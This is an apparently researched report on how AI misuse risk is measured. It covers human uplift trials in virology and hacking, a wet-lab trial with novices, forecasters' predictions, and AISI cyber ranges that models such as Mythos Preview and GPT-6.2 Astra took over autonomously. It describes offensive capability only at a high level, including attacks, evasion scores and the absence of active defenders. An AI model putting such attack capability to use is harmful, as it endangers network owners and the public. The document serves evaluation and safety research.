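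Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. But because the control score was 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points, below both thresholds for significant risk. Anthropic considered the measured ratio of 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it couldn't rule out the danger.

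A harder trial tested whether models could help people with PhDs write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Deloitte's rubric included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably have ruined the procedure. The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, with control scores and gains worked out from the other figures.

| Model | Score with model | Control score | Gain | Ratio | Average critical failures |
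|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 10 points | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 22 points | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 33 points | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two thresholds. Either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing ability. Opus 4.5 fell 0.03 short of the first threshold, and would have crossed it if the people using the model had scored one percentage point higher on average.

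A difference that small can't justify a decision, because the trial had only ten people with the model and eleven without. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points (again an assumption), the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.5. A model with a true ratio of 2.2 would come out below 2 in almost a quarter of such trials. To rule out a doubling, Anthropic would have needed the whole interval to lie below 2, which would have required many more participants or a much smaller effect.

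The ratio also obscured much of the change since Opus 4, rising by only 8% while the gain in points rose by almost half. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days, twice as long as the Opus 4 groups, and Anthropic says the extra time raised the control group's score. A higher control score lowers the ratio for any given gain, so the result depends partly on the deadline. Nothing suggests that harm changes abruptly at a ratio of 2. Anthropic called both thresholds highly conservative and warned that success on paper may correlate poorly with success in practice.

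For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the trial with six people using only the internet, ten using Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve using Mythos Preview. The scores usually quoted are 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, a ratio of about 1.7. One summary gives the control score as 0.27, which would make the ratio about 2.4. Neither figure would have counted as crossing a threshold, because Anthropic no longer used the ratio as a benchmark.

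Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the threshold of 4.5 set for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic now required fewer than 1.8, reasoning that the task concerned a known, published protocol.

The stricter threshold makes some sense because it is nearer the point where working protocols would stop being rare. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, about one protocol in 180 would avoid them all at an average of 4.5 failures per protocol, compared with about one in seven at an average of 1.8. Anthropic had also said that it might revise the old threshold. But registering a threshold in advance gives much less protection if the company can replace it before testing the model that would have crossed it.

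The same trial shows how noisy these comparisons are. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. Both groups worked for 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. Small groups and changed conditions seem more likely to explain the difference than a worse model. In five runs without a person, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists apparently added little to what it could do alone.

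### Newer trials with teams

Anthropic changed the study design again for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI models and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

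Anthropic considers this result its strongest sign so far that a model can substitute for specialist knowledge. But every pair used the model, so the exercise doesn't show that specialists would have beaten generalists without it. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The time saved is also an estimate, not a measured difference from a control group.

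In a second exercise, five teams of three non-experts planned a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. How much people think a model helped them is evidently a poor substitute for graded results.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic evaluated a later model, urges the company to expand its evaluations with people and to involve third parties.

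### Trials of hacking

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a much larger trial of cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recruited 157 people, from novices to technically skilled users, between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three complete attack chains.

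Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. A trial can't measure uplift well on tasks this hard, because AI may really help people and still leave nearly all of them unable to finish. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing whole attacks were not statistically significant.

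Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models helped them get started, which could be through basic knowledge, motivation or both. If they are right, these models would mainly have increased the number of people who attempt an attack, and most of those people would still have failed at the later steps.

The finding was out of date before RAND published it in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. People in the earlier trial had eight hours, while Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that needed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

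One of the models built on another's progress against a target, so not every attack started from scratch, and no one was defending the targets. But these details can't explain such a large difference from the earlier trial, which measured what people could do by asking a chatbot for advice and then carrying it out themselves. Once an agent could carry out the attack, the person's lack of skill mattered much less.

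Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest with a similar result. Of the 36 challenges, the 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight completed significantly more of them than the 958 human-only teams did. However, teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, and stronger teams may have been more likely to use them.

To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift varies with benchmark scores. Evaluators could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looked worrying, which would save months. But predictions based only on chatbot trials could easily have missed the change that agents brought, because the way people used models changed along with the scores.

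### How these studies go wrong

Most of the trials have too few participants to support a reassuring conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. If 10% of the control group succeeds, a pass-or-fail study needs about 28 people in each group to detect an increase to 50% with the reliability they recommend, and about 325 in each group to detect an increase to 20%. A company that planned its study to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a doubling, which may still be dangerous when many people are trying.

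Refusals can hide a model's ability in these trials, just as they lower its own test scores. Participants in RAND's 2024 study used public chatbots that sometimes refused to help. In the later cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A low result from a public version is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability. Anthropic avoids this problem by giving participants a version without safeguards.

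Control groups that don't use AI are also getting harder to find. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and a participant can open a chatbot on a phone. Zhang and colleagues logged the use of models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from threefold to twofold. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials about problems like these. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of tasks and fixed versions of the testing software, which would at least make trials easier to compare.

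Graders may reward the way a model writes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out as a list of steps. A grader who likes thorough, orderly writing may give such answers extra credit, and may also guess that they were written with AI. A rubric doesn't entirely solve this. On one of Anthropic's automated virology tasks, the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81, above the company's threshold of 0.80, while Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below it. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points on the rubric, and doesn't think the newer model knows less.

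Conversely, a plan that would fail can earn a high score. In the Opus 4 trial, people with the model averaged 63%, yet every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Counting such failures separately, as Anthropic does, is more informative than an average score. But it doesn't measure hands-on skill, which evaluators can assess only by watching people do the work, as researchers did with novices in the Active Site trial.

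## Trials in a real laboratory

Trials that put beginners to work in a laboratory are rare, and most of the early ones were short or had ten participants or fewer. The exception is a summer 2025 trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied subjects related to biology, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5,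 all without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Three covered the core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

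The trial avoided some of the problems that affect written studies. The researchers blocked AI websites and AI search summaries for the control group. Only four people in that group later admitted occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Staff judged each sample without knowing which group it came from. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure, but they did so before anyone analysing the data knew who had used models.

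Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

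The researchers chose the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three-quarters of the time.

Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit from the models. People with models had a success rate 14 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). That second result is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the higher chance of a false positive.

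People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, more people in the group with models had completed each step, with one exception. Anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so the 22 results aren't independent evidence. A statistical analysis that accounted for this put the probability that models helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

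### What the result rules out

The trial was much too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. Only five people in the control group finished, so 13 people with models, more than two and a half times the control group's rate, would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

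The trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. A fivefold increase in completions now looks very unlikely for these models and participants, but a doubling remains possible.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, with about a one-in-seven chance of no benefit. The same analysis estimated that models made a novice 1.32 times as likely to finish all three core tasks. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would have multiplied to nearly threefold, so there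 is no sign that the benefits compounded.

One reason may be that the same people tended to succeed at everything. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about 2% of the control group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. More people produced a virus with models than without (about 14 compared with 9), but only four of those 14 had also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are so small that the pattern could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if models helped with most of the work but not with assembling DNA, which held many participants back.

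The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, they worked only four hours a day and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker with a year might accomplish much more, with or without a model.

### Why high test scores didn't carry over

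The models in the trial had already beaten most experts on written virology questions. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models of about the same generation made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate on written and computer tasks. Active Site estimated an improvement by a factor of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. The two studies had different participants, but the gap is large and model progress can't explain it.

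Biology tests usually use clear questions that experts have written in the correct terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a cell culture might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

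Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. Between the second week and the eighth, people with access to the models came to think they were less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

These findings seem to support the view that the need for tacit, hands-on skill protects us from novices, but a later analysis complicates this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that takes no manual skill: choosing the right materials and method.

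Of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials, only 29 began the hands-on stage with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original records showed that 56 of the 60 had requested the correct materials, which made it look as if most of them had failed at the bench, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

If all 60 participants had started with the right materials and method, and had done as well as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, bad advice clearly prevented some participants from succeeding, and better models can correct it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models also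 handled badly worded questions, the kind novices ask, much worse than the 2026 models.

Some of the skill may be easier to learn than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a beginner can learn routine techniques within weeks, while the expert judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. It also argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine techniques. The trial partly supports this: more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although that takes sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But fewer than one in five produced a virus, even with everything supplied, so learning the basics was evidently not enough for most people in eight weeks.

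### A smaller trial with an easier task

Before Active Site published its results, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

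Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but the successes it describes across both attempts add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results are weak evidence about what either group could have done alone.

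The pilot is more useful for what it revealed about running such trials. While designing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and people found the video and speech distracting. Written answers from o1 seemed to solve these problems, though users complained that their length slowed the work down.

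Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because if most people succeed anyway, a model has little room to improve on them. Active Site had the opposite problem, with a sequence of tasks so hard that almost nobody in either group finished it. Another Los Alamos recommendation addresses both problems by splitting a procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. Active Site did this only in part. Participants could work on some tasks in parallel, but they couldn't try to produce a virus until they had grown cells.

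Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance, because people vary too much and the groups will always be too small. They prefer a detailed record of where people succeed and fail, and the transcript analysis shows how valuable this can be. But a company that has to decide whether uplift is "significant" also needs to know how large the effect could be, which a trial of ten people can't show.

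### What forecasters expected

Active Site's result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

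| Group | Internet only | With models | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is to begin. They were closest on the ratio, however, because they expected novices to do fairly well without AI. Seventeen virologists and one trial are too few to show much about who forecasts best.

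The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed, though respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then.

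This is a small change for people who had expected models to more than double novices' success. It may be partly because the question included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether novices can use AI. The respondents thought a different result would matter more. Their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

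These answers are among the few published attempts to connect an uplift result to a level of harm. A fivefold increase in success only about doubled the estimated risk, which suggests that harm rises much more slowly than uplift. But the answers are judgments about a hypothetical trial, and nobody can check them against a series of real outbreaks.

The same forecasters expected little progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before evidence emerged that bad advice had caused many of the failures and that newer models no longer gave some of that advice. Parry and colleagues point out that scores on AI benchmarks have risen faster than most forecasters expected. If laboratory success also rises faster than expected, the completion rate could reach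 11% well before 2030.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Critics of the trial object that it studied novices, the group AI is likely to help last. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a model good enough to help a novice will already have been helping skilled people for some time. A company that waits for novices to succeed would react too late. The best-known biological attackers weren't novices. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and investigators concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher was behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

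The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives another reason to study people with some training: experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who moves into virology needs far less help from a model than a student with no laboratory experience.

Defenders of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a massive scale if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with PhDs would include 0.2 on average. A biologist's chance of success would have to be 1,500 times a novice's for the two groups to pose the same risk.

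The numbers make this argument look stronger than it is. A novice's chance of completing a real attack may be so close to zero that a factor of 1,500 is plausible, and the comparison leaves out people with some training but no PhD. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone, according to Jia and colleagues, so this middle group greatly outnumbers people with PhDs. It may be the most important group to test, but no laboratory trial of AI uplift in this group appears to be public.

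Better reasons for starting with novices are that many safety frameworks set their thresholds by what novices can do, and that before the trial nobody knew how many could complete such tasks unaided. In a personal account that METR published, one of the co-authors regards this baseline as one of the trial's main contributions. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, people can compare it with the baseline.

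Novices are also easier to study because they all start from roughly the same point, so random assignment produces comparable groups. Experts vary more, since one may have three years of experience and another twenty, but having each expert work both with and without a model would address this problem. According to the METR account, trials with experts will be substantially harder, partly because success is difficult to define when the research is new, and researchers should begin pilots now. Novices are therefore a reasonable choice for a first trial, but the result gives little reassurance about trained people.

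### Old models by the time of publication

Active Site published its results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The results therefore mostly describe models that were no longer the best available when the trial ended, let alone at publication.

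Medical research also lags behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between a model's release and the publication of studies about it. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). The average delay across all studies grew from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in the spring of 2026. The methods that provide the best evidence about what happens when people use a model are often the slowest.

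A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it can't run an eight-week trial for each model. METR proposes running separate trials about every six months to show how well quicker tests predict laboratory performance. If each trial took as long to publish as Active Site's, the newest laboratory evidence would always come from models about eight to fourteen months old. Researchers could shorten the delay by recruiting continuously and giving each new group of participants the latest models.

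Time and experience are bigger obstacles than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of the LAB-Bench question set, and adding another model to an existing trial is fairly simple. But four people spent more than a year on the trial, and few teams have the necessary experience. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a serious risk. A company can do this for a model on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

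Active Site has said it will repeat the trial, but no repeat with models from 2026 appears to be public. Other laboratory work since then answers different questions. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, a collaboration with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, tested how well GPT-5 could propose experiments and improve them based on the results. It assessed the quality of the model's ideas and doesn't show what a beginner could do with them. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments (OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). These tasks come closer than most written tests to the problems that Active Site's participants failed to overcome, but they test the model alone rather than a person using it.

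The METR account concludes that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, and decide in advance which results would make them switch the safeguards on. Good filters against biological misuse probably take months to develop. If a company began work only after a trial had found clear uplift, people would be using the model without those filters for those months as well as during the trial.

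## Testing whole cyberattacks in simulated networks

Evaluators can test a whole cyberattack more easily than a whole biological attack. In a cyber range, they can reset the network after each attack and run the test again, without recruiting participants or waiting months for results. Success rates on these ranges have sometimes jumped from one model to the next, and the way the range works can explain part of the jump.

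### Why evaluators moved on from puzzles

Earlier cyber tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges, or simulated networks, because the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and largely left out defenders' monitoring. A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take experts days or weeks.

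A model that does well on single tasks may still fail to combine them, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that such failures are common when models have to put tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate risk, but these particular failures suggest the opposite, because a test that misses them makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

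The puzzles also became too easy. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert hours, that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. The longest puzzle would take an expert about 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how well these models would do on longer tasks.

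### Steps completed and attacks completed

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network but no login details. Evaluators can count how many steps it completes or record only whether it finishes. Counting steps helps them compare weak models that don't finish. But because the chances of success at each step multiply, a model can get through most of the steps and still rarely complete an attack.

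The published counts differ partly because AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the earlier checkpoint, and AISI's May 2026 update covers the later one. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported two completions in ten attempts, but the May update gives three.

| Model | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
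|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 |

Most of the earlier Mythos checkpoint's improvement over Opus 4.6 came from three runs that completed all 32 steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so the overall average of 22 doesn't describe a typical run.

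Two models can also have the same average number of steps but very different completion rates. In an invented example, one model finishes six runs out of ten and averages 7 steps in the other four, while another finishes two and averages 19.5 steps in the other eight. Both average 22 steps overall, but the first completes three times as many attacks.

The same problem appears in real results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. When NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated Kimi K3, the model scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, then the strongest cyber model that anyone could download. But Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

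A completion rate based on ten runs is only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, the later one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five.

Other evidence suggests the later checkpoint really was better. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network and never completed the attack. The later one completed it in three of ten runs. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so an evaluator who tests one version can miss a substantial improvement in the next version of the same model.

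Step counts are still useful for tracking models that don't finish. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models, found that GLM-5.2 got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI points out that a stall like this could mean the model lacked the skill for one step or couldn't keep a long plan going. A model that lacks one skill may finish once it gains that skill, while a model that loses track of long plans will probably stall at another step.

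### What the computing budget does to a pass mark

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each run of The Last Ones. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview. Those results would never have met the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, which is a completion rate distinguishable from zero.

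Scores on AISI's puzzles rise more smoothly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens allowed per attempt, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. This is probably because the puzzles vary in length, and those that take people longer also take models more tokens, so each larger budget lets models solve more of the longer puzzles. On a single long task such as The Last Ones, a model's completion rate can stay at zero until the budget is large enough.

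AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the score follows the logarithm exactly, each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

score = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million)

| Budget per attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 20 million | 23% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |

Suppose a company has decided to strengthen its safeguards once a model scores 20%. This model scores below that threshold with 10 million tokens and above it with 20 million. The company therefore needs to report the token limit along with the result, and a company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by setting a low limit.

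Attackers aren't bound by the evaluator's token limit. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a puzzle cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a serious attacker could easily afford. Evaluators have more reason to economise because they need to run many tasks, with several attempts at each. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker can buy twice as many with the same money, which in this example adds about five points to the score without any change in the model.

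Prices already differ widely between models. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's low price didn't make up for its model's weaker ability, and it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model.

Scores can't exceed 100%, so the logarithmic pattern must eventually end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off with few steps completed, and the later Mythos checkpoint had levelled off at a high average, though still below the full 32 steps. A low score is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability once the curve has flattened. Even then, the test itself may be limiting the score, for example if it handles the model's memory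 of earlier work badly.

Small token budgets also hide differences between models. Folkerts and colleagues, who had tested models on The Last Ones, found that these differences often become clearer at large budgets, according to the paper. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 and makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A company that tests every model at the same small budget can compare them fairly but may still underestimate how quickly they are approaching a threshold.

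AISI therefore recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets. Irregular has also proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for many attempts to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an attack would cost someone who used the model efficiently. A government determined to break into a particular network might pay far more, so it isn't safe to stop testing at that budget.

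### A hardened network

AISI's first two ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders, and AISI had planted weaknesses that formed a route to the goal. After models had completed both, AISI needed a harder range to tell the best models apart.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The simulated network follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted attack route. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but gave them no other guidance.

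AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number and cost of the runs.

| Model | Runs completed successfully | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
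| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with AISI's five months of work. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one. A fairer comparison would be with skilled people attacking the same network.

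The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI was particularly struck by this approach, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

### What Zero Energy left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the public would not get the same help from the released versions.

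The lack of active defenders probably matters more. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the range had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI system responding to alerts. In a real company, 15 hours of unusual activity would give a security team many chances to notice an intruder. Some evidence suggests that the new models aren't much better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's single-task tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while scores on finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. These tasks differ from those in Zero Energy, but the results suggest that the gap between Sol and Astra might be smaller on a network that people were watching.

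A setup error also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from the outside.

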